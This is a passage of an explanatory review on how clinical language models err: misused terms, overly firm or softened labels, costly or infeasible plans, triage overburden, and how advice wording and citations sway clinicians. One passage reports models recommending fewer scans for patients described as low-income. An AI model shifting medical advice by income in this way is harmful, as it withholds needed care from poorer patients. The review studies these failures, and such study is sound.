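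In seven cases, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear treatment recommendation and asked for more examinations. Those cases account for all of its disagreement with the board about whether to aim for a cure. It mentioned PET-CT, a scan that shows active tumour tissue across the body, for eight patients, and required one before giving further advice for another five. The board recommended this scan for one patient, and one other had already had it. Some board members wanted the model to set out a treatment plan for each possible scan result, so that the patient wouldn't lose time. The model's hazard figure may be lower partly because it sometimes recommended no treatment that could be judged dangerous.

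The other model, gemma-3-12b, led to the study's only changed decision. Its output mentioned an incidental CT finding that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation.

The researchers also sorted the written comments that described potential hazards. The table gives the number of patients affected by each type of error.

| Type of error | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
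|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 | 4 |
| Misreading of the case | 3 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Semantic | 0 | 1 |

The table lists only one semantic error, but it may undercount misused terms because it leaves out comments that didn't describe a hazard, and a misused term can also count as a misread case. In one example, model output described a panendoscopy as an R1 resection. In a panendoscopy, doctors examine the throat and upper airways through a scope and may take tissue samples, while an R1 resection removes a tumour but leaves microscopic traces behind. Advice based on that mistake could focus on treating the traces while the whole tumour was still there. In a similar error, model output described a tonsillectomy done for diagnosis as an attempt to cure the cancer.

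The models also confused neoadjuvant treatment (given before surgery) with adjuvant treatment (given after surgery) and with primary radiotherapy (given as the main treatment). In some cases the context made the meaning clear, but in others the board couldn't tell what the model was recommending. Many of the factual errors also concerned adjuvant treatment. The models sometimes left it out for patients with risk factors or recommended it for patients without them.

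Another example is the invented word "pulmocarcinoma". A reader can guess that it means lung cancer, but not whether the tumour began in the lung or spread there from the throat, which can determine whether a cure is possible. The researchers found that the models tended to lose track in complicated cases, such as patients with a second cancer in the lung. They suggest that smaller models lack a firm specialist vocabulary and so build such words by recombining parts of real medical terms. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

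### Labels that are too firm and paraphrases that are too mild

The label "stage 3b diabetic nephropathy" in the invented metformin reply was wrong because it was too specific, and such a label can end the search for other explanations too soon. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) tested whether models can identify when a patient's findings don't yet settle the diagnosis. In one case, the findings fell short of the criteria for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, and could also have indicated autoimmune hepatitis. DeepSeek-R1's answer did not reflect this uncertainty. Doctors treat the two diseases with different drugs, so a premature label could lead to the wrong prescription.

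Plain-language versions of medical text can have the opposite fault. The clearest example is now mainly of historical interest because it used the August 2023 version of GPT-4. For *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand* (2024), Salam, Kravchenko and colleagues wrote 20 fictitious heart MRI reports based on real ones and had GPT-4 write three explanations of each for laypeople. Two heart radiologists then marked any passages that concerned them.

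Of the 34 annotations, 21 (61.8%) concerned misinterpreted medical terms, and most of these misinterpretations understated a finding. In one report, the wall between the heart's two main chambers was up to 19 mm thick, a sign of left ventricular hypertrophy (abnormal thickening of the heart muscle). GPT-4 called it "a bit thick". For another report, GPT-4 correctly explained the damage from a heart attack but ended by saying that the left side of the heart was mostly normal. The radiologists considered a few of these passages potentially dangerous, since a patient who remembered only the reassuring ending might see no need for a follow-up appointment.

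Such passages were uncommon. The radiologists marked 25 of 2,252 sentences (1.1%) as incorrect or lacking relevant information, and 9 (0.4%) as potentially harmful. The paper incorrectly prints these shares as 0.01% and 0.004%. The radiologists also strongly agreed that the explanation was factually correct in 113 of 120 ratings. A model can therefore score high for accuracy even when it has softened an important finding.

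A paraphrase can also narrow a term. When a psychiatrist wrote "No suicidality", GPT-3.5 changed it to say that the patient did not express suicidal thoughts. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues point out that suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour. Someone who read only the new version couldn't tell whether the psychiatrist had ruled those out.

### Do larger models make fewer terminology errors?

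Models misuse medical abbreviations. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked models to expand 100 abbreviations from a Boston hospital's discharge notes, giving them as little context as possible.

| Model | Parameters | Correct expansions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 54% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 55% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 66% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 64% |
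| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not published | 96% |

The first four models were trained on the same text, so the differences between them mainly reflect size. Newer training also helped. Llama 3.1 nearly matched a LLaMA model four times as large.

The remaining errors often involved shorthand that is common in hospitals but rare online. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) means that the patient has no fever and that measurements such as pulse and blood pressure are steady. It occurred 10,766 times in the hospital's discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only about 12 documents in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, used it in that sense. Every model except Claude got it wrong. Across all 100 terms, frequency in the notes was almost unrelated to frequency in Dolma (correlation 0.15).

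Training on hospital notes can partly make up for a model's small size. MeLLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters, reached 84%, compared with 61% for the general model it was built on. But its training text included notes from the same hospital database as the test, an advantage it might not have elsewhere. Claude's 96% might not hold elsewhere either, because the test used shorthand from one Boston hospital, which is a poor guide to abbreviations used in other countries, such as the "FGC" that a tool in Kenyan clinics misread.

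Larger models also apply fewer wrong diagnostic labels, but they miss about as many conditions as smaller ones. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or liver disease, was present in 380 patients' notes. Among the Llama 3.1 models, precision rose from 54.4% at 8 billion parameters to 67.6% at 405 billion, while recall was nearly unchanged (75.9% and 75.8%).

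Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a statistical model to all the open-weight systems. With a tenfold increase in size, the odds that a label was right rose by a factor of about 3.6 (a log-odds coefficient of 1.275 for precision), while the odds of finding a real condition rose by only about 6% (0.055 for recall).

The best model in each of the four families tested had an F1 score between 70.7% and 72.5%. This apparent ceiling may be partly due to mistakes in the answer key. A medical student labelled one set of notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the other, and a senior radiologist checked only samples, so some answers counted as errors could be correct. All 46 models were also old by the time the results appeared in November 2026.

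Two other tests on hospital notes also found models applying false labels. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, found 97% of patients' conditions, but only 40% of the labels it applied were right. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), gpt-oss-120B and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, found almost the same share of the correct diagnostic codes, but 90% of the codes from gpt-oss-120B were right, compared with 59% for Llama 3.3. The two models come from different developers, so size is probably not the only reason for the gap.

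Size has helped less with recognising when a diagnosis is uncertain. In the test that included the liver case, general models with 70 billion parameters recognised uncertainty with an average accuracy of 0.40, and five much larger ones averaged 0.52. ConfiDx, a 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for this task, scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

More capable models can be worse at keeping an unsupported diagnosis out of a summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* planted possible diagnoses in patients' records. Of those that often accompany the patient's main illness, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters repeated 10.2%, while the version with 31 billion repeated 31.2%. Larger models did not always repeat more, since Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters repeated only 9.7%, but the two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the most.

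The researchers had told the models to write only from the notes and to keep any expressions of doubt, so the models were partly following instructions when they repeated the diagnosis. They nearly always presented it as a possibility instead of a fact. A model that follows a record closely will also reproduce its mistakes, and the usual scores for summary quality barely changed when this happened.

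## Why do models recommend what cannot be done?

A reply can use every medical term correctly and still recommend a drug that the clinic doesn't stock. Advice can be infeasible for several reasons, and the information needed to identify each one is kept in a different place. The examples in the table build on the invented metformin case.

| Obstacle | Example | Who or what holds the information |
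|---|---|---|
| Drug or test not available | The pharmacy has run out of empagliflozin | The stock register |
| No specialist within reach | The nearest nephrologist is a day's drive away | The clinic's staff |
| Cost | The man would have to pay for the urine test himself | The price list and the patient |
| Staff time | Nobody is free to phone him each week about his blood sugar | The rota |
| Local protocol | The national guideline names a different second drug | The guideline |
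| The patient's circumstances | He drives a lorry and can't return for three months | The patient |

These obstacles also change at different speeds. A national guideline may stay the same for years, but a drug can run out overnight, so a model with an up-to-date list of approved drugs could still recommend one that is out of stock.

Longer plans are more likely to include a step that the clinic can't carry out. If each step independently has a probability q of being possible at a given clinic, the probability that the clinic can complete all k steps is qᵏ. With q at 0.9, that probability is 73% for a three-step plan but only 35% for a ten-step plan. Real shortages tend to occur together, which would make the second figure somewhat higher.

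### Lost confidence in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers. In early 2024 it added a tool based on GPT-4o to its patient records. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (Obong'o et al., 2025) analysed usage data from February to October 2024 and collected the views of 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers. Clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit the setting, for example when it suggested a drug that was unavailable or outside the local protocol.

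*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which reviewed records from the same clinics, also found recommendations for tests that the clinics couldn't perform and drugs missing from local formularies (lists of the medicines a health system uses). According to the paper, such mismatches often explained inappropriate advice. Its counts only weakly support "often", since reviewers classed just 3 of the 115 harmful responses as unsuited to the culture or context. But they classed 54 as recommending an inappropriate medication, and that group may include some off-formulary drugs.

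The paper also argues that these few mismatches led clinicians to ignore much of the tool's good advice. The staff's accounts are good evidence that they lost confidence in the tool, but can't establish how many useful suggestions went unused for that reason, because busy clinicians might have ignored them anyway.

Penda's clinics are also fairly well equipped, with laboratories, imaging and reliable supplies. The same tool would probably recommend unavailable care more often in a remote clinic that stocks few medicines.

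### What the model has to work with

A medical record describes the patient but contains little about the clinic. Penda's software combined a standard instruction with the clinician's notes from the visit, and the input averaged 670 tokens, or roughly 500 words. The developers had not trained the model on Kenyan patients' data or supplied it with Kenyan guidelines. If the blood-count machine had broken the week before, the input would not have included that fact unless the clinician had written it in the patient's notes, and clinicians rarely need to do that for their colleagues.

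The missing information can be ordinary. In one of the tool's errors, GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and healthy people have slightly lower readings. The city's altitude is easy to look up, but no clinician there would think to record it. The NHS failures over how care works in practice show that wealthier health systems have unwritten conventions too.

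The other common explanation is that much of the medical text used in training comes from rich countries and describes hospitals with scanners, laboratories and specialists. A model trained on such text will tend to recommend what those hospitals have. The Kenyan safety paper treats its examples of unavailable drugs and tests as confirmation of this explanation. The examples are consistent with it, but a model trained on perfectly balanced text would still have no information about what a particular clinic had in stock.

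Researchers could separate the two explanations by submitting the same cases with and without a stated constraint. If the model adjusted its advice appropriately when the constraint was stated, missing information would be the main problem. The Kenyan ratings tentatively support this explanation, since 78% of the records described no constraint that called for different advice, and reviewers thought the model had fully adapted its advice in nearly all the rest. However, the reviewers also relied on the records, so they could have missed shortages that nobody had written down.

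The way people question and test models may also contribute. Guidelines usually describe the best care, and asking for "the most appropriate management" encourages a model to recommend that care. *Sense and Sensitivity* suggests that developers optimise models for general helpfulness and often test medical models with factual questions, without considering the trade-offs that clinicians face. Rewarding models for complete lists adds to the problem, and one family doctor who reviewed CLR-voyance objected to its long lists of tests.

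### The cost of models' plans

The largest comparison of costs is a study in *NEJM AI* led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that the researchers gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real American outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a plan, which the researchers compared with the treating physician's documented plan. They priced the tests and referrals at 2026 rates for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

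Twenty of the systems were general-purpose models. Their average costs come from TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), and the number of new drugs comes from Yesil's *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (2026). The cost of referrals in the table is the total minus the cost of tests.

| Average per visit | Physicians | General-purpose models |
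|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |
| New drugs | 0.59 | 1.14 |

The average cost of a plan ranged from $209 to $599 by model, so even the lowest average was more than twice the physicians' average. Plans from the other four systems, all built for medicine, cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians' plans.

Much of the difference came from the 66.5% of visits at which the physician had ordered no tests. The AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of these visits, depending on the system. The plans often contained a standard set of blood tests, including a blood count, thyroid and cholesterol tests, and a test of long-term blood sugar.

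TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included orders that the physician had left out, so not all of the extra orders were wasteful. The physicians had also seen their patients, while the models had only a written account. A doctor who sees that a feverish child is alert and playing may reasonably skip a blood test that would be sensible to order after only reading about the fever. Part of the $217 gap may therefore be due to the models having less information. The study did not follow patients, so it can't show whether the costlier plans would have made anyone healthier.

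Whether a higher cost makes advice infeasible depends partly on who pays. An insured American patient might get every test on the list, while someone who pays in cash might get none. For a clinic with a fixed budget, $10,000 would cover 103 visits at the physicians' average cost and 31 at the models' average.

According to Yesil, a prompt that mentioned cost lowered the models' average to 2.5 times the physicians' figure, and one that asked for a sparing but safe plan lowered it to 1.4 times. The models could evidently write cheaper plans but did not by default.

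### Do models always recommend too much?

Other studies disagree widely about how often models recommend unnecessary care. The University of Melbourne's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* describes a test in which ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did but recommended unnecessary tests in over 90% of cases and unsuitable drugs in more than half. For a patient with asthma, a chatbot sometimes suggested antibiotics or a CT scan. The four-drug plan for hypertension in the 2025 general-practice benchmark was similarly excessive. A clinic with only one of the four drugs in stock could have treated that patient well if it was the right one, so unnecessary treatment can also make a plan look impossible when adequate care is available.

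By contrast, an Israeli study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases, according to the Hebrew-language article *Language models rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026). The models' errors were concentrated in areas where doctors also disagree, which makes it harder to say that the models were wrong.

The gap between 5.4% and over 90% is too large for the choice of models alone to explain. The rate also depends on which cases researchers choose, how they phrase the question and what they count as unnecessary. A model may correctly reject a specific test when asked about it, but still include it in a plan written from scratch.

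Models can also diagnose cases at lower cost than doctors. *Medical Economics* describes a test in which Microsoft's diagnostic system worked on 56 difficult cases with a budget of $8,000. It found the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which may have led them to order more tests than usual. Doctors also have reason to order many tests in difficult cases, so there is more to save than in a routine visit, which may need no tests. The Microsoft system also had a budget, which the models in the *NEJM AI* study were not given in their ordinary prompt.

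### Overburden and harm in triage

A model could avoid all unnecessary care by telling every patient to stay at home, or avoid all missed care by sending everyone to hospital. *Sense and Sensitivity* therefore measures overburden (unnecessary escalation) separately from harm.

The researchers collected 1,954 cases from online medical questions, cancer patients' messages and exam-style descriptions. For each case, a model had to decide whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. Ten physicians also made these three decisions for about a third of the cases. The five models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, MedGemma-27B, Qwen2.5-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

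GPT-4o's overall accuracy (91.7%) was similar to the physicians' (90.5%). But most models had higher overburden rates than the physicians, who scored low on both measures. Part of the physicians' advantage comes from the scoring, since their own votes decided the correct answers.

Low overburden did not guarantee safe advice. On the question of managing at home, Qwen2.5-32B caused less overburden than several other models but much more harm when the researchers reworded some of the cases. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did badly on both measures, recommending care to people who didn't need it and giving harmful advice to others.

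The rewording changed the patient's gender or tone but was intended to leave the medical problem unchanged. When patients described their symptoms in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by about 10 percentage points, and overburden often rose. A clinic that relied on such a model could receive more unnecessary visits because its patients wrote more expressively.

A newer tool for patients had the opposite problem. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which ChatGPT Health advised people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that called for immediate emergency care. A reviewer who measured only overburden would have rated this advice favorably.

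### High scores on Kenyan vignettes

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can take local conditions into account. Nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote thousands of vignettes (short written cases) from their own practice, each with a question. The researchers sampled 507 and tested GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma on them between July 21 and August 4, 2025. They also used answers from 51 Kenyan doctors, most of whom had less than a year's experience.

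Six Kenyan family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. For attention to cultural, regional and resource-specific factors, o3's answers averaged 4.86 and the doctors' answers 4.33. This was one of the doctors' best results, whereas their answers averaged only 2.58 for including all the critical information.

These scores seem to conflict with the complaints from Penda's staff, but the two groups of models were given different information. Mwaniki and colleagues told each model that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and that a community nurse was asking for help. The prompt also told the model to suit its advice to that nurse's practice and to use local guidelines where appropriate. These instructions are enough to make a model favour common drugs and simple tests over specialist care.

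The vignettes may also have helped. A nurse who writes a case to ask for advice has reason to mention that the clinic has no oxygen or that the ambulance is two hours away, because the answer depends on it. A clinician who fills in a record during a consultation mainly documents the patient's condition, and most of the Kenyan records described no constraints. A model could therefore do well on the vignettes and still recommend an unavailable drug when it has only the record.

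The raters also judged whether the text took local factors into account, which is easier to do in writing than carrying out the plan is in practice. An answer could earn a high mark by citing Kenyan guidelines and proposing referral "if available", even if the nurse's own clinic lacked the first drug on the list. A doctor who ruled out an unavailable test without saying so might get less credit. Mwaniki and colleagues accept that some of the doctors' lower scores may reflect sensible adaptation to drug supplies, costs and workload.

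Length probably helped the models too. The doctors wrote by hand, and their answers had a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A longer answer has more room for alternatives, one of which may suit the clinic. The two raters in each pair often disagreed. Their weighted kappa for o3 ranged from 0.03 to 0.34 across the 11 qualities they rated, although kappa tends to be low when nearly all the scores are high.

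In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Neither group knew which plans were assisted. Although the study did not measure feasibility separately, it supports the suspicion that a plan can seem better to a physician reading the notes than to one treating the patient.

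### When the clinic can't provide what the patient needs

Mwaniki and colleagues regard a treatment recommendation as irrelevant if the clinic doesn't have the drug, even when the advice is correct in principle. That is reasonable when the clinic has something else that works nearly as well, but too strict when it doesn't, because the patient still needs the treatment and may have to go elsewhere for it.

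Suppose a woman comes to a rural clinic with a fever, a severe headache and a stiff neck, and a model recommends a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the lower spine to test for meningitis. The clinic can't do one, but the clinical officer can still learn from the recommendation that meningitis is a serious possibility and that the woman needs a hospital. If the model left out the test because the clinic couldn't perform it, her illness might look less urgent.

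A recommendation that ends there is still incomplete. The clinical officer also needs to know that the woman should leave at once and which antibiotic to give her before the journey. A useful reply would state the care she needs, then what to do with the resources available. In the metformin case, by contrast, the advice to see a nephrologist the same day would mean two days of travel for a problem that a repeat blood test might resolve.

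One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether knowing about the unavailable option would change what the clinician does next. Recommending the lumbar puncture is useful by this test because it leads the clinician to refer the patient. Naming a brand of tablet that the pharmacy doesn't carry makes no difference if an equivalent is in stock. Reviewers who record only whether a clinic could carry out a recommendation would count both as the same fault.

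The Kenyan clinicians' loss of confidence suggests that repeating such recommendations still has a downside. A clinic that can never do a CT scan gains little from having one recommended in every reply. But a record of the recommendations staff can't carry out could help managers decide what to buy, if someone first removes the tests patients didn't need.

Adapting advice to what a patient can afford carries a different risk. ObserveNow reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine models 1,000 emergency scenarios and varied the description of the patient. For the same symptoms, the models were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients described as having a high income, and often advised no further tests for those described as having a low income. The richer patients may have been over-tested, so the difference alone doesn't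 show which group got better advice. But a patient's income doesn't affect whether a scan is medically necessary. If a patient needs a scan and can't pay for it, the clinician has to know it is needed in order to look for a public hospital, a subsidy or a cheaper test.

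## Do clinicians act on faulty advice?

The order to stop metformin immediately can harm the patient only if the clinical officer carries it out. Researchers have used written cases to test how the wording, citations and explanations in advice affect how clinicians respond to it. In two studies of ordinary work in Kenyan clinics, clinicians ignored much of the good advice and accepted some harmful advice.

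### Instructions and warning flags

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether phrasing changes the influence of biased advice. In 2021 they recruited 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line, all about men in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

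One group decided without advice, and the others saw a recommendation from one of two language models. The biased one was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw its advice worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model recommended medical help, participants in the flag group saw no flag.

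The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio above 1 means clinicians were more likely to choose to call the police.

| Advice shown to clinicians | African-American, compared with white | Muslim, compared with no religion mentioned | Model recommended the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Biased, as an instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
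| Biased, as a flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased, as an instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Unbiased, as a flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police for 30% of such men, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to 55%, and one of 0.87 lowers it to 27%. Only the biased instructions made clinicians treat the men unequally to a statistically significant degree. Participants without clinical training reacted similarly, so clinicians' expertise did not clearly protect them.

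Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, so their analysis doesn't show whether the instruction and the flag had different effects. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the two differed in how closely clinicians followed the biased model (2.82 and 0.87) and in the effect on Muslim men. The difference for African-American men (1.54 and 1.12) could be due to chance.

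In an interview for *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022), Hammaad Adam's explanation is that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people interpret the situation for themselves. That fits the results, but the two versions also differed in content, since the flag described a risk and the instruction named an action. In the metformin case, the equivalent of a flag would be "this dose is above the recommended limit for an eGFR of 38". The experiment can't show whether "consider stopping metformin" would work like the flag or like the instruction.

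The flag may also have weakened good advice. The unbiased model's recommendation to call the police had an odds ratio of 2.74 as an instruction and 1.57 as a flag, although that difference could also be due to chance.

The result may not carry over to treatment choices. Clinicians rarely have to choose between an ambulance and the police, and in that experiment they had no guideline to consult and no patient to examine. However, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* cites another experiment in which incorrect AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants. There is no similar test that varies only the firmness of advice about a drug or a dose.

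### Vague advice is easy to ignore

Research on guidelines gives a reason not to soften everything. Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues (2012), in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, cite a Dutch study of 61 general practitioners who made 12,880 decisions covered by national guidelines. The doctors followed clear recommendations in 67% of decisions and vague ones in 36%. (The review prints the second figure as 35%, but the count was 826 of 2,280.)

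Wording is probably only part of the explanation. The same doctors followed controversial recommendations in 35% of decisions and uncontroversial ones in 68%. They were also less likely to follow advice that required a change in their routine. A guideline panel may write vaguely because its members disagree or because the evidence is poor, and doctors may ignore the recommendation for the same reasons.

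An experiment with written cases gives more direct support for clear wording. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, physicians who received specific recommendations ordered more of the tests that patients needed than physicians who received vague ones. They also ordered fewer unnecessary tests, perhaps because the specific recommendations also specified when a test wasn't needed.

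But advice can be clear without being firm. "Consider halving the metformin to 1,000 mg a day, and repeat the eGFR" specifies the dose and still leaves the decision to the clinician. "Consider adjusting treatment" is tentative and vague, while "stop metformin immediately" is specific and firm. The developers of the NHS medication tool asked for commands because they found "consider" too vague, but they could have asked for the name and dose of the drug instead.

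Whether firmness helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that firmer wording makes clinicians follow an extra share d of recommendations, whether those are right or wrong. If a share r of the recommendations are right, following a right one brings a benefit B and following a wrong one does harm H, the average effect per recommendation is

d × (r × B − (1 − r) × H)

Firm wording does more good than harm only when r, the share of recommendations that are right, is greater than H / (B + H), where H is the harm from a wrong recommendation and B is the benefit from a right one. If a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as a right one does good, more than 75% of recommendations must be right for firm wording to be worthwhile. By this reasoning, certainty inflation is harmful because it gives more influence to weak recommendations, which are less likely to suit a given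 patient.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations can also make advice more persuasive, and they are supposed to help clinicians check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model.

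Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. They were told to judge the sources separately from whether they thought CORA's answer was correct.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. No comparison group answered twice without assistance, so a second look at the question may explain a little of the gain.

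The overall figures hide a large difference in how physicians responded to wrong advice. The table includes only cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
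| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, but the difference is far too large to dismiss as chance.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so their result doesn't prove that the citations caused physicians to give in to CORA's wrong answers. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The questions on which a source seemed to back the wrong answer may also have been the hardest. In a stronger test, researchers would show the same wrong answer to some physicians with a citation and to others without one.

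Trusting the citations was also reasonable on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they saw none. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so physicians who always accepted its answer would have scored about five percentage points higher than they did. They rejected right answers in 61 cases and accepted wrong ones in 17.

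This does not justify always accepting the answer. The study counted every error equally, but a missed melanoma is much worse than a wrong name for a harmless rash. A physician who always agrees also provides no check on the tool. Still, the result does mean that a clinician can behave sensibly and be misled by a citation that looks relevant. A busy reader might also have accepted the misused citations that Almeida and colleagues found in breast-cancer advice.

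### Reasons and lists

An explanation lets the clinician check the advice, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without advice from GPT-4. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, and a third got step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

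| Format of GPT-4's advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that this format helped radiologists spot mistakes, while a list of five diagnoses made it seem that every plausible one was already included.

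Radiologists given a single diagnosis with almost no reasoning followed wrong advice about as rarely as those given a full argument, so the reasoning may not have protected them. The list seems to be the problem, although the evidence for that is also thin. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, and some wrong diagnoses may have been easier to believe than others. The study also counted radiologists as following GPT-4 if they reached the same wrong diagnosis independently.

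Step-by-step prompting also made GPT-4 right more often, which would have helped radiologists who accepted its answer. One analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another used only cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in all three formats, and the advantage was no longer significant. This second analysis had less data, but its result suggests that better answers accounted for part of the gain.

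### Showing the advice first

The largest experiment on explanations also tested timing. *Nature Medicine* published it on August 4, 2026, and the details here come from an earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to give up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. An image-recognition model supplied a diagnosis that was right about four times in five. Some physicians saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret pictures.

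Another 623 people without medical training had the easier task of telling melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. GPT-4V's explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the diagnosis was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The diagnosis alone had smaller effects, raising accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowering it by 14.6 points when wrong.

The AI helped the physicians, and its wrong diagnoses hardly reduced their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu says that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence.

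That conclusion needs a large qualification because the physicians' first diagnosis, made without help, was right only 11.5% of the time. Someone who would have been wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by following wrong advice, so the test had little power to detect harm. The people without training started at 69.7% on their own task, so their accuracy could drop much more. The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task are a fairer comparison, and they relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

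The physicians also often did not follow the AI's correct advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. They often listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. They may therefore have resisted bad advice partly because they were reluctant to put any AI diagnosis first.

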